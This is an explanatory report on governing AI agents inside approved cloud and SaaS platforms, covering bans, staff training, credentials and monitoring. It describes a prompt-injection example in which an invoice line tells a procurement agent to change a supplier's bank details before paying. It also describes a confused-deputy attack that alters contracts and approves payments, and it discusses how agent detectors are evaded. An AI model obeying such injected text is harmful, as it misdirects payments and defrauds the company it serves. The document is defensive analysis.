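# Do Shadow IT rules and zero trust still work for AI agents inside trusted cloud and SaaS platforms?

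## How do AI agents come to act inside trusted cloud and SaaS platforms?

An AI agent is software in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions and tools carry them out. Unlike a chatbot that answers questions about an invoice, an agent can open the invoice, compare it with the contract and pay it. Companies now run agents inside the cloud and SaaS (software as a service) platforms that already hold their work. On a cloud platform, a customer rents computing power and storage from a provider such as Amazon or Microsoft. SaaS platforms are applications such as Slack or Microsoft 365, which the provider runs and customers use over the internet.

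Shadow IT is technology that people in an organisation use without the IT department's approval, and organisations usually respond with bans, staff training and monitoring. Zero trust is a security model under which an organisation evaluates each access request instead of granting access based on network location. Both are awkward to apply to agents inside approved platforms, because the software has approval, the credentials are valid, and the action happens on the provider's machines, where the customer may see little of it. Such an environment is called a trusted plane, which a provider runs and in which approved software acts without crossing a boundary that the customer watches.

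### Model, tools and results

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To make an agent, developers wrap a program around the model and give that program tools, which are functions that do things like search a mailbox or write to a database. The program sends the model the task and a description of each tool. The model returns either an answer or a request to use a tool with specific inputs, such as searching the mailbox for invoice 1047. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model, which picks the next step. This repeats until the model returns a final answer or the program reaches a limit on steps or cost.

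*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the same cycle. It excludes systems in which a model answers only from its training data or from documents fetched by a search. That seems sensible, since those systems can give a bad answer but cannot approve a payment.

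Real agents have more parts, including memory, planning workflows and triggers, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Triggers are the conditions on which an agent starts work, such as a new email or a time of day, so an agent may run for weeks with nobody at the keyboard. Some agents also create sub-agents for parts of a task.

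The program, not the model, accesses the mailbox, using whatever credentials its developers supplied, so the permissions that matter are the ones those credentials give the tools. Instructions and tool results reach the model as one body of text, and the model has no fully reliable way to distinguish its operator's commands from text in a document. Because the model chooses its steps as it goes, nobody can list beforehand exactly which calls a task will need. Booth and colleagues leave open how to set "least privilege", the smallest set of permissions that does the job, for software whose actions its owners cannot fully predict.

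### Control plane and data plane

Which part of a platform an agent can reach matters a great deal. Cloud providers separate the control plane, where customers create, configure and delete resources, from the data plane, where those resources do their ordinary work. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* traces the terms to network routers, where the data plane moves packets and the control plane sets the rules for moving them. On AWS, creating a storage bucket is a control-plane action, while adding a file to the bucket or reading one from it is a data-plane action.

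Permissions are managed through the control plane. In AWS's *Appendix A*, the control-plane commands include those that create a role (a named set of permissions that people or programs can take on) and attach a policy to it. An agent with data-plane access can read, leak or corrupt what a data store contains. With enough control-plane access, it could also create accounts and widen permissions, possibly its own.

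Safeguards on the control plane often don't apply to the data plane, and vice versa. Microsoft's *Azure control plane and data plane* gives the example of a lock that prevents users from deleting a database but still lets them empty it with ordinary queries. Control-plane access can also lead to data access. On Azure, permission to manage a storage account does not include permission to read its data, but Microsoft notes that anyone who can obtain the account's keys can use them to read the data.

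SaaS products have much the same split, between an administrator's console and the mailboxes, files and messages. An assistant that summarises mail works on the data side. The Microsoft 365 Admin agent, which Microsoft (2026) opened to all administrators in July, works on the control side. Administrators use it to configure and manage services by conversation, and it needs their approval before it changes anything.

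### Four routes in

A vendor can turn on an agent inside software the customer approved long ago. In early 2026 Slack, the workplace messaging service, replaced its old Slackbot with an AI agent that searches messages and files, drafts documents and draws on connected apps such as calendars. Administrators on the larger enterprise plans had until 9 February to decide who could use it. If they did nothing, the agent was scheduled to turn on for all members from 10 February.

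GitHub, where many companies keep their source code, has done something similar with its Copilot assistant. Agent mode in the code editor was already on for every user when GitHub (2025) gave administrators a switch for it, and the switch was set to "Enabled" by default. A broader rule followed in September 2026. Digital Matters' *GitHub Copilot Default Enablement* (2026), quoting GitHub's documentation, reports that any finished Copilot feature an administrator had not configured would turn on from 22 October. The rule covers the setting for connections to outside tools. Under the change described in Microsoft's *Decoupling admin controls for agents on/off from Researcher and Analyst* (2025), the Researcher and Analyst agents stay available to everyone with a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence, even in organisations that have disabled Copilot agents.

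Vendors do not always turn agents on by default. Copilot Cowork, an agent for long, multi-step tasks, is off until an administrator enables it, according to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* (2026). Microsoft charges for Cowork by usage, which may partly explain this default.

Employees also build agents themselves. With a low-code tool such as Microsoft's Copilot Studio, people who don't program can build an agent from ready-made connections to other services and share it with colleagues. Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents* (2026) bases its headline figure on the company's own usage data for agents built with Copilot Studio and a simpler tool, Agent Builder, over 28 days in November 2025. An agent counted as active if it was in production and had at least one exchange with a user or one run on its own during that period. So the practice has reached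 most very large American companies, but a company with one agent that ran once would count the same as a company with thousands. Agents can also remain after their makers leave the company, and Microsoft now lets administrators set a rule that transfers an Agent Builder agent to its former owner's manager.

An employee can give a third-party agent access to the company's platform by clicking "connect" and accepting the permissions it requests. The agent can then access the platform while running on its own provider's servers. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, for example, has a connector to Microsoft 365. Outside tools can also plug into the platform vendor's own agent. Microsoft launched Copilot Cowork with nine partner plugins, including Miro and monday.com. Microsoft warns administrators that its agreements do not cover data that other companies' services process.

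Who may give this consent depends on the platform and its settings. In late 2025, GitHub added an option that stops repository administrators from installing apps without an owner's approval, and its *December ‘25 enterprise roundup* (2025) presents the option as a way to prevent "shadow‑IT" installations. The routes can also merge when a vendor itself turns on connections to third-party services. Google's Gemini assistant gained connectors to seven outside business applications in September 2026, and Digital Matters' *Gemini Defaults in Google Workspace* (2026) lists them as on by default for users with Gemini access.

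Finally, an organisation's own engineers can build an agent and run it on the cloud platform they already use. They choose the model, tools, credentials and logs, so they have more control than anyone on the other three routes. They also tend to build agents for more powerful jobs. Booth and colleagues suggest possible uses that include deploying software and responding to security alerts. The IT department usually knows that such a project exists, but that doesn't mean anyone has checked each of its permissions.

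### Where an agent's authority comes from

However an agent arrives, it can do nothing until a service accepts its requests. Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorisation determines what that person or program may do. People mostly authenticate with things like passwords and phones, but software needs other methods.

A service account is an account that belongs to a program instead of a person. An API key is a long secret string that a program sends with its requests, and the service will generally accept it from anyone who has a copy. An OAuth token is a credential that lets one application act in another, within a list of permitted actions called scopes. For example, an application that only has a scope for reading mail cannot send it. The consent screen of a third-party application is usually a request for such a token. OAuth matters particularly for agents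 because the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for finding and calling outside tools, relies on it. Attackers can steal any of these secrets, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners single out keys and tokens that never change, that several agents share or that an organisation protects poorly.

An agent can act through the session of the person using it. The new Slackbot works roughly this way: it can search everything in the organisation's Slack, but Slack limits each answer to material that the person asking could open. Copilot Studio has a similar option, "User authentication", which Microsoft recommends when an agent fetches data that only the user may see or does work on the user's behalf. This approach requires someone to have signed in. It prevents a junior employee from reaching the finance director's files through an agent, but it doesn't limit the agent to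 its task, because the session carries all the employee's permissions, and most employees have far more than any one task requires.

An agent that works overnight needs credentials it can use without a person present. Companies commonly give it a shared service account, often one that other programs already use. Anyone who can instruct the agent can then indirectly use that account's permissions to some extent, regardless of their own permissions.

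In Copilot Studio, the maker of an agent can connect a tool with their own login, which the agent then uses for everyone. The login belongs to one person but works like a shared account. Microsoft warns that users may retrieve information or take actions that only the maker's account permits, yet the platform allows both maker and end-user credentials by default. Administrators can forbid maker credentials, but agents that run on a schedule or in the background then fail because no user is present to sign in.

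The remaining option is to give the agent its own identity. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that developers build each agent as a "distinct principal" with its own keys or certificates. A principal is an entity that a system can identify, grant permissions to and link to actions in its records.

### A procurement agent

Engineers at a hypothetical manufacturer with 1,200 suppliers have built an agent that handles about 400 invoices a month, nearly all of them under €5,000. The agent runs on the company's cloud account. It reaches the email, contract and finance systems, which are all SaaS products, through a service account that two older reporting programs also use. When an invoice arrives by email, the agent reads the message, has an outside service turn the scanned invoice into text, looks up the supplier, compares the price with the contract, approves the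 payment and replies to the supplier. Invoices above €50,000 go to a finance manager, but no person is involved in handling the rest.

The agent has six tools and nine permissions:

| Tool | Permission | What the agent holds | What one ordinary invoice needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Mail reader | P1. Read email | 40 mailboxes in purchasing and finance | 1 shared mailbox |
| 2. Mail sender | P2. Send email | Any address | The supplier's address |
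| 3. Contract store | P3. Read contracts | All 6,000 | 1 contract |
| 3. Contract store | P4. Edit contracts | All 6,000 | Nothing |
| 4. Supplier register | P5. Read supplier records | All 1,200 | 1 record |
| 4. Supplier register | P6. Change supplier records, including bank details | All 1,200 | Nothing |
| 5. Payment system | P7. Read invoices and payments | All | 1 invoice |
| 5. Payment system | P8. Approve payments | Up to €50,000 each, with no daily limit | The amount of 1 invoice |
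| 6. Scan reader | P9. Send attachments to an outside service | Any attachment | 1 scanned invoice |

Processing an ordinary invoice requires seven of the agent's nine permissions, and only a small part of the access each of those seven grants. The agent has P4 and P6 because the engineers picked a ready-made "editor" role for the contract store and the supplier register. Nobody has reviewed the list since launch. No single permission looks outrageous, but P6 and P8 together let the agent change a supplier's bank details and then send money to the new account.

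The numbers are made up, but the situation comes from guidance by agencies in five countries (the "Five Eyes" intelligence partners), which CISA (2026), the US cyber agency, announced on 1 May. In their scenario, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts to reduce friction, and evaluates the permissions only at deployment. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, much like the scan reader here, and uses the agent's authority to alter contracts and approve payments. The agencies call this a "confused deputy", a program led by an outsider to misuse its legitimate authority. No alert goes off, and the audit logs look legitimate because every action takes place under a trusted identity.

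An attacker may not need to break into any tool if they can use prompt injection, which means placing text in material an agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. For the procurement agent, this could be a line at the foot of a supplier's invoice instructing any software that processes it to update the bank details before paying.

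## Do bans and staff training still work when the agent arrives inside approved software?

The manufacturer's procurement agent breaks no rule about unapproved software, because the company's own engineers built it to work in systems that the company officially uses. Shadow IT rules cover tools that employees bring in and the IT department has never reviewed. Silic and Back (2014), in *Shadow IT*, apply the term to unapproved hardware as well as software. The shadow software they found most often was "greynet" programs (network software, such as messaging clients, that staff install themselves), content apps and small utilities. Each is a separate product that somebody decided to install.

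The usual response is to ban products, train staff and monitor traffic. A ban works only if someone must choose to adopt a separate product. Training works only if a person makes the risky decision, and monitoring works only if the IT department can see the traffic.

*Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT* (Klotz, Kopper and colleagues, 2019) reviews 107 works on Shadow IT published between 2000 and 2018. Of these, 27% discuss setting policies, 22% monitoring and 11% awareness training. While 41% discuss the shortcomings of official IT systems as a cause of Shadow IT, only 5% discuss fixing them as a remedy.

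### What bans do to people's behaviour

Klotz and colleagues think a complete ban is usually unreasonable because Shadow IT often makes people more productive, and forbidding it can hurt their motivation. They think a strict ban may make sense for critical processes and highly regulated businesses. A later review of 67 studies, *Shadow IT Transformation in the Post Pandemic Digital Workplace*, also treats Shadow IT as something to manage rather than eliminate. Most of this is informed judgement, since only 16 of the 107 works that Klotz and colleagues reviewed used a purely quantitative design, and more than half relied on interviews.

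*Leaving the Shadow* (Fürstenau, Rothe and Sandner, 2020) provides some of the most concrete evidence on what companies do after they discover a shadow system. It reconstructs the histories of 27 systems from 35 interviews at organisations based in Germany or Switzerland. The organisations shut down four systems, replaced eleven, transferred four to the IT department and left eight with the business units that had created them. The systems that ended nearly always had both technical problems, such as an outdated platform, and human ones, such as dependence on a single developer. These proportions may not hold elsewhere, because the study covered only systems that people were willing to talk about and often relied on one person's account of each.

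Still, these organisations had options that a customer doesn't have with a vendor's built-in agent. They could rewrite a shadow system, move it to the IT department or let its owners keep it. A Slack customer can't run Slackbot itself, but can restrict the agent or switch it off if Slack offers a setting for that.

Samsung's ban of May 2023, a well-known case of Shadow AI from the early days of chatbots, restricted a tool that the company had previously permitted. Within about twenty days of Samsung allowing ChatGPT, three engineers had submitted semiconductor source code, defect-detection algorithms and the transcript of a confidential meeting to it, according to *Governing Bring Your Own AI* (Bello and Hastings, 2026). The ban, which Samsung called temporary, covered ChatGPT, Google Bard and Bing's chatbot on devices at work in one large division (KED Global, *Spooked by data leak, Samsung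 bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools*). Samsung threatened to dismiss people who misused the tools (Gordon, 2023, *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots*) and was reportedly building its own for translation, summaries and software development (Jo, 2023, *Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak*).

These reports date from the week of the ban, so they don't show whether it worked. The Japan Times (2023) quotes the concern behind Samsung's ban, which was that chatbot providers store data on external servers, where it is hard to retrieve or delete. A company that uses SaaS has already accepted that for its messages and files. When an agent is added to the same application, the data may not go anywhere new, but software can now act on it.

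A large survey seems to show that bans backfire. University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) asked employees who use AI at work about behaviour such as uploading company information to public tools or otherwise breaking policy. Among those whose employer had banned generative AI, 67% admitted to such behaviour, compared with 56% where a policy guided its use and 33% where there was no policy. The workplace findings come from more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*, so sampling error is not the main worry.

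But the comparison is much weaker than it looks. Under a ban, any use of generative AI breaks the rules, so the figure would be high even if the ban had cut total use by half. The denominator excludes people who obeyed and stopped using AI. Companies may also impose bans because their staff have already been careless.

The same survey offers weak evidence that bans deter some people. About 27% of employees never intentionally use AI at work, and 14% of those said one reason was that the tools were not approved or allowed. That is roughly 4% of all employees, which is not trivial when only 6% say their employer has a ban. Some of the 4% may work at companies that have never approved a tool. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) cites several works arguing that restrictive rules push AI use into informal channels. The survey is consistent with that theory, but also with bans reducing use and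 leaving only the most stubborn users.

The survey also covered only intentional use, with instructions to leave out AI that works behind the scenes in tools such as email filters. It therefore provides little evidence about an agent that runs in the background of approved software.

### Why one model finds that prohibition barely helps

Bello and Hastings give the verdict on bans a number. Their subject is "bring your own AI", meaning employees who do company work through personal accounts on services like ChatGPT. They describe five levels of governance and assign each a set of technical controls from a list of seven. The list includes gateways that block particular websites and data loss prevention, which stops confidential text from leaving. They then calculate a gap, which is roughly the share of the protections in existing AI frameworks that a company cannot enforce:

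gap = 0.77 × (1 − 0.9 × active controls ÷ 7)

The starting value of 0.77 rests on their assumption that a company can enforce only a quarter of a framework's coverage when the employee owns the account. Putting their five levels into the formula gives these results:

| Level | Active controls | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prohibition | 0 of 7 | 0.77 |
| 2. Awareness | 1 of 7 | 0.67 |
| 3. Guardrails | 3 of 7 | 0.47 |
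| 4. Integrated | 6 of 7 | 0.18 |
| 5. Optimized | 7 of 7 | 0.08 |

Prohibition leaves the gap at its baseline because Bello and Hastings define it as a policy with no technical controls. They call their model "deterministic and parameterized, not empirical", and they note that changing its assumptions within their chosen ranges can alter the size of the improvement but never its direction. A company that banned ChatGPT and also blocked the website would have at least one of the seven controls, so it would no longer be at level 1 as they define it.

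The model supports only the claim that a ban nobody enforces does very little. It can't be used to estimate how much an enforced ban achieves. It also omits training, because Bello and Hastings saw no defensible way to quantify its effect. A personal ChatGPT account is also nearly the opposite of an agent in an approved platform, where the company owns the accounts and has an administrator's console.

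### What a large trial of security training found

The evidence on training is better, because researchers have run randomised trials. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. Phishing messages trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving up a password. The organisation randomly divided employees into five groups and sent everyone one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link saw a training page, which was either static or interactive and either generic or specific to that email. The control group saw only an error page.

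Training helped a little. The odds of clicking were 9.5% lower in the trained groups, an average difference of 1.7 percentage points, or about 17 fewer clicks per campaign in a company of 1,000 people. The choice of email mattered far more. The click rate was 1.8% for an email about an Outlook password and 30.8% for one about vacation policy. By the eighth month, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

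Employees also had to take a general security course every year. Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between how recently people had taken it and how often they clicked. That comparison was not randomised, but it gives little reason to expect much from annual AI training.

The effect was small partly because people mostly ignored the lessons. More than half of the training sessions lasted under ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Among employees assigned interactive pages, those who had finished one had 19% lower odds of clicking later. The lesson may have worked, or careful people may be more likely to finish lessons. An earlier trial by Lain and colleagues, with 14,000 employees over 15 months, found no benefit and some evidence of harm.

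The closest parallel for agents is a third-party agent's consent screen, where an employee busy with other work has a few seconds to decide whether to click. Brief, general training is unlikely to work much better there. One employee's approval can be enough to give an agent access, so a large company remains exposed even if training modestly reduces careless clicks.

Unlike a phishing email, which contains a deception that someone can learn to spot, the consent screen of a legitimate agent may be entirely honest. The employee has to judge whether the agent needs all the access it requests, which is harder to teach in a minute. However, the trial tested only short lessons for a whole workforce. I would expect more from a serious course for the few dozen people who configure platforms and build agents, but the trial didn't test one and I have no other evidence for this.

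The trial is of almost no use once an agent is running. When the procurement agent reads an invoice with a malicious instruction at the bottom, no employee sees the invoice before the agent acts, so even well-trained staff have no chance to catch the instruction.

### Which of the four routes a ban or a course can reach

Bans and training work best when an employee connects a third-party agent, because the company can ban the agent by name and the employee has to accept its permissions at an identifiable moment. They can miss changes made afterwards. OAuth scopes don't specify whether a fixed program or a language model decides how to use the access, so a scheduling application that already has permission to read mail and calendars could add an agent without showing a new consent screen if the agent needs no further scopes. The company's original approval would still apply to the changed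 application.

Agents that employees build are harder to deal with. Klotz and colleagues had already listed low-code platforms in 2019 among the developments that let business units make their own systems. When the company supplies Copilot Studio, a rule against unapproved software doesn't obviously cover what employees make with it. An employee can therefore use an approved product to create a shadow agent, which works in the organisation without registration or approval. The company could ban employee-built agents outright, but then nobody would be allowed to use a tool it pays for.

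Training is relevant because the maker decides things such as whether colleagues will use the agent through the maker's own login. But these makers are ordinary employees with other jobs, much like the people who closed the phishing lessons within ten seconds. Clear rules could help employees who don't know they are breaking them. Klotz and colleagues cite a finding that 80% of employees who violate IT standards do not know they are doing so, and in the Melbourne and KPMG survey 56% said they had used AI tools at work without knowing whether it was allowed. A clear rule would not help someone who knows it but misunderstands what a shared login exposes.

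For engineers, the difficulty is often speed. Developers can call an AI provider in a single request with a personal or team API key, and *AI Trust OS* (2026) argues that no manual process can register new systems at that pace. A ban on unregistered keys would at least make the expectation clear, but it would not have affected the procurement agent, which was an official project. Training could have helped, because an engineer who understood the ready-made "editor" role might have chosen a narrower one that did not let the agent change bank details. That choice affects about 4,800 invoices a year, so it is worth spending more than an hour on.

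Agents can also make some of the decisions that bans and training are meant to influence. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, note that agents on employees' computers can install packages, start tool servers and schedule scripts, all with the user's privileges. An employee may have chosen the agent without choosing the tools it leaves behind. Canale and Soulis argue that Shadow IT could grow exponentially if agents create such tools faster than companies retire them. This argument rests on a model, and they have not measured the growth rate.

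Bans and staff training are least effective when a vendor turns on an agent in software the company already uses, because no employee chooses to adopt it. Someone who had read a memo against unapproved AI could open Slack, find the new Slackbot and reasonably conclude that the company had approved it. Training can still influence what people ask the agent to do, but it can't keep the agent out. Administrators can, if they notice the vendor's announcement and change a setting before the deadline.

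### Turning a ban into a setting

Much of this counts against memos and annual courses, not bans themselves. A company can sometimes enforce a ban far better inside an approved platform than Samsung could enforce one on public chatbots, because Samsung had to keep employees away from other companies' websites. If an administrator switches off an agent on a SaaS platform, the platform stops offering it, whether or not employees agree with the rule or remember the training.

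Administrators can similarly control third-party agents by restricting consent, so that the platform refuses an employee's grant of access or sends it to an administrator for review. With a stricter allow list, the platform accepts connections only from listed applications, or lets employees consent on their own only to those. GitHub similarly offers an option to require an owner's approval for new apps. These controls also reduce the training needed, since only a few reviewers have to understand scopes, instead of the whole workforce.

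I think this is a strong answer for third-party agents, and a company has little excuse for letting all its employees approve any application. It is less complete for the other routes. Administrators can switch off an agent only if the vendor provides a switch that covers it, and Microsoft's switch for Copilot agents doesn't cover Researcher and Analyst. If the vendor turns new features on by default, a ban lasts only as long as administrators keep up with them. Switches can also block too much. For example, the Copilot Studio switch that forbids maker credentials breaks the scheduled agents that rely on them.

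An allow list is limited because its entries are applications. If a reviewer approves a contract-review agent without narrowing its permissions, the agent can connect, but nobody has decided whether it should read all 6,000 contracts to check one invoice. A three-week queue for approving agents could also send employees back to personal accounts, since slow IT departments are a recurring cause of Shadow IT in the work that Klotz and colleagues surveyed.

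The standard remedy, which Bello and Hastings recommend, is to offer an approved alternative, and a ban probably wouldn't last without one. But the evidence that alternatives displace unapproved tools is mixed. Klotz and colleagues cite a study by Haag and colleagues in which people who used shadow systems found the official system just as useful as non-users did, which suggests that improving the official system may not be enough. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, 70% of employees who used AI at work used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer. Those figures add up to 112%, so at least 12% used both.

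The approved alternative to an unapproved agent will often be the one built into Microsoft 365 or Slack. If employees switch to it, the company has dealt with its Shadow IT problem, but it now has an agent with access to its mail and files. Government agencies advise giving agents low-risk tasks, which would limit the damage they could do, but someone still has to decide what each approved agent may do.

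The exception that Klotz and colleagues make for critical processes may point to a better use for bans. The manufacturer could ban a combination of actions instead of a product, so that no agent may both change a supplier's bank details and approve a payment. This rule is easy to state and would remove the most dangerous pair of permissions from the procurement agent's list. But to check compliance, the company would have to know which agents it has and which actions they took. A change of bank details would appear in the records under the service account that the procurement agent shares with two other programs.

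## Can monitoring find these agents and tell their actions from a person's?

Suppose a supplier's bank details change overnight and the manufacturer's next payment goes to the new account. To investigate, the manufacturer has to know that the procurement agent exists. It then has to work out whether the agent or one of the two reporting programs on the same account made the change, and whether anybody wanted it. Finding an agent, attributing an action to it and judging that action are separate tasks, and a company can be good at one and bad at the others. A complete list of agents doesn't show which of them changed the bank details, and even a log entry that names the agent doesn't show whether it was following an instruction hidden in an invoice.

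### How many companies know which agents they have

Few companies seem to have a current list of their agents. *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reports a survey that Strata, an identity software company, commissioned from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. In the survey, 21% of organisations kept a real-time inventory of their agents, 32% had records that lagged behind, 32% planned to build an inventory within a year, 8% had none and 9% weren't sure.

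The association ran another survey with Token Security, which sells security for machine identities (the accounts, keys and tokens that software uses). 68% of organisations claimed high visibility into their agents, yet 82% had found at least one agent or automated workflow in the past year that their security or IT staff hadn't known about. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) attributes the mismatch to misplaced confidence. That is partly fair, but the 82% is less damning than it sounds, because it would include a company that knew about 299 of its 300 agents and then found the last one. It would also leave out any company that never looked. Both sponsors sell products for this problem and the association's summaries give no sample sizes, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

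The unknown agents most often turned up in internal automation, language-model platforms, SaaS tools with built-in automation, and workflows that developers had made. Many of these are products the company had presumably approved.

Security teams also lack visibility into developers' machines. Canale and Soulis report that Snyk, a security vendor, analysed nearly 10,000 developer environments and found that 50.8% of developers had installed at least one MCP server (a program that offers tools to agents). Snyk also estimates that security teams see about a third of their organisation's AI software, based on customers of its own discovery product.

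### What each monitoring tool can detect

Companies already own several kinds of monitoring tools. Most date from a time when the main worry was an employee's laptop connecting to an unapproved website, so they work much less well when one cloud service calls another.

| Tool | What it records | What it misses when one cloud service calls another |
|---|---|---|
| Network proxy | Connections from devices that send their traffic through it | The whole call, if the traffic never crosses the company's network |
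| Cloud access broker | Use of cloud applications in its catalogue, usually from traffic logs | The call itself, unless the broker also collects the provider's logs |
| Data loss prevention | Sensitive text in the uploads, messages and files it can inspect | Data that moves directly between two providers |
| Endpoint tool | Programs and connections on a company device | The whole call, because nothing runs on the device |
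| SaaS audit log | Actions in that one product, with an account and a time | Actions in other products, and often which program used the account |

Proxies and brokers miss some activity even on a laptop. Microsoft's broker has a catalogue of more than 31,000 applications, with categories for generative AI and MCP servers, but it can't discover an application outside the catalogue. Canale and Soulis point out that a network tool records a connection but not the program that made it, so an approved application and an unapproved script look the same if they call the same AI provider.

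The destination of network traffic doesn't help identify an agent inside an approved platform either. An employee who asks Slackbot to search the company's messages produces encrypted traffic to Slack, as they did before Slackbot became an agent. If Slackbot then calls a connected calendar, the request goes from Slack's servers to the calendar provider's without passing through the company's proxy.

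The procurement agent is easier to watch because the manufacturer's engineers run it on the company's own cloud account. They can route its outgoing traffic through a gateway and log every call. The manufacturer couldn't do this with a third-party agent on its vendor's servers, but the employee's original consent would usually leave a record. In Microsoft's identity system, Entra, consent to an agent creates an audit event called "Add delegated permission grant". A security team can search for these events to find agents that no network tool would detect. The search would miss an agent that a vendor later added to an already connected application.

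Agents that operate a web browser as a person would are easy to recognise. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) reports 100% detection under five levels of evasion, the hardest of which replayed cursor movements recorded from real people. The agents were still detectable because automation software triggers clicks through code. Website owners can use this method, but it doesn't work for calls between two services, which involve no cursor or browser session.

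### Why behaviour alone does not identify an agent

A company that doesn't know an agent's name could look for software that behaves like an agent. Canale and Soulis argue that this can't work by itself, and they tested the argument on a Windows laptop.

They divide everything observable about a program into identity and behaviour. Identity covers any name, whether of the program or of the service it contacts. Behaviour covers the rest, such as which processes the program starts and when it connects. Two programs are "behavioural twins" if they behave identically but have different identities. For example, one might send requests to an AI model while the other sends the same pattern of requests to an index of software packages. For any detector *f* that uses only behaviour:

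if behaviour(a) = behaviour(b), then f(a) = f(b)

If a is an agent and its twin b is not, the detector either misses a or wrongly flags b. Canale and Soulis rightly call this trivial, but it matters because ordinary software can come close to being an agent's twin. When a developer installs a package with npm, a standard tool, npm downloads files over an encrypted connection and runs commands, much as a coding agent does.

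Their bench had 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components and 9 benign workloads, and they ran them all 5 times. Most of the agents sent harmless commands to the computer and repeatedly contacted a real AI service with an invalid key, so no model ever answered. The AI components were software that isn't an agent by itself, such as a program that calls a model but has no tools. Three of the benign workloads exactly matched agents on the bench, and most of the others were routine developer jobs.

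Canale and Soulis compared their own Agent Detector with a list of known program names and two behavioural rules. Agent Detector first checks for signs of identity, such as a connection to a known AI service, and then whether the program also runs commands. These are the majority outcomes over the five runs with an ordinary user's rights:

| Detector | Agents found | AI components flagged | Benign workloads flagged |
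|---|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 of 12 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| Rule 1: a script interpreter with an encrypted connection that runs commands | 9 of 12 | 1 of 3 | 4 of 9 |
| Rule 2: any program with an encrypted connection that runs commands | 10 of 12 | 1 of 3 | 4 of 9 |
| Agent Detector | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 9 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and the npm installation. Agent Detector flagged none of them.

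The perfect score overstates how well the tool works, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. They had corrected earlier versions that failed on the same test bench, and they ran every scan within seconds of an agent starting. Two of the 12 agents showed up in only three of the five runs. In separate robustness tests, Agent Detector missed an agent that used an unlisted relay to reach its model, a script that ran for five seconds and an agent inside a Linux virtual machine. The behavioural rules were also crude, so the results don't rule out that a better one, perhaps based on the timing of a model's streamed answers, would work.

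Timing was the biggest weakness. One agent called its model every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds after each call. Canale and Soulis scanned the computer 40 times at random intervals over about seven minutes and found the agent in 15 scans (38%, 95% confidence interval 23% to 54%).

Agent Detector scans every hour in normal use, so it would probably find an agent that people use all day, even though only about one scan in three succeeds. If each scan independently had a 15-in-40 chance, the tool would have about a 98% chance of finding this agent during eight hours of continuous use. If the agent worked for one hour a day, the chance would be about 90% over five days. These estimates apply only to a provider with its own address range, such as Anthropic. Other providers share addresses with unrelated websites, and the tool can recognise a connection to them only while the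 computer still stores the result of looking up the provider's name. In the tests, the computer stored it for five minutes at most.

The experiment covers laptops only. Canale and Soulis excluded agents that run entirely in a provider's cloud, because those agents leave nothing on the laptop to detect. Slackbot and the procurement agent both run that way, so the 12 out of 12 and one in three results don't measure detection rates inside a trusted cloud or SaaS platform.

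The twin argument also applies to the manufacturer's payment system, where the problem is worse. On a laptop, Agent Detector can separate an agent from its twin by checking which service each program contacts. In the payment system, the procurement agent and the two reporting programs share one service account. If the agent and a reporting program both read invoice 1047, their requests could match in both behaviour and recorded identity. No analysis of the payment system's log could then separate them. Giving the agent its own account would solve this problem for very little money.

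### How fast undiscovered agents could multiply

A company can't deliberately retire an agent that it hasn't found, so detection matters for the exponential growth that Canale and Soulis fear. Their model counts the scripts and other unapproved tools that employees' agents leave behind, some of which are agents themselves:

tools next month = (1 − δ + σφ) × tools this month + ρA

Here A is the number of employees who use an unapproved agent, and ρ is the number of tools each of them creates with it per month. The company retires a share δ of the tools each month. A share φ of the tools are agentic, and each of those creates σ more tools per month without a person. If σφ is greater than δ, the number of tools grows exponentially even if no more employees start using agents.

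For an illustrative case, take a company where 200 employees use unapproved agents and each creates one tool every two months, which adds 100 tools a month. Suppose that 20% of all tools are agentic. None of these numbers is a measurement, and the company starts with no tools:

| Illustrative assumptions | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools never create tools (σ = 0), company retires 5% a month | 920 | 1,420 | 1,910 |
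| Each agentic tool creates one every two months (σ = 0.5), company retires 5% a month | 1,590 | 4,450 | 35,400 |
| Each agentic tool creates one every two months (σ = 0.5), company retires 15% a month | 920 | 1,420 | 1,910 |

Better detection matters a great deal here if the company acts on the findings. Raising the retirement rate from 5% to 15% exactly cancels the effect of tools creating more tools.

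The model's most important assumption is σ, the rate at which agentic tools create new tools without anyone asking. In this example, growth is exponential only if each tool creates more than one new tool every four months. Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of this rate. They have evidence that agents increasingly take actions, but not that the things agents make go on to make more things. The exponential case also ends with 177 tools for every employee who uses an agent, and computing budgets or lack of use would probably stop the growth well before that. σ is therefore worth measuring, but the model is a poor basis for a forecast.

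### Two log entries for one payment

A company that knows an agent exists still has to identify the agent's actions. Suppose the procurement agent's engineers had connected it to the payment system through the login of a purchasing clerk, Anna Weber. At 02:14 the agent approves an ordinary invoice. The table compares the resulting log entry with one from a system that records agents separately. The entries are invented, but their fields resemble those in Microsoft's and GitHub's logs.

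| Field | Borrowed user identity | Agent named |
|---|---|---|
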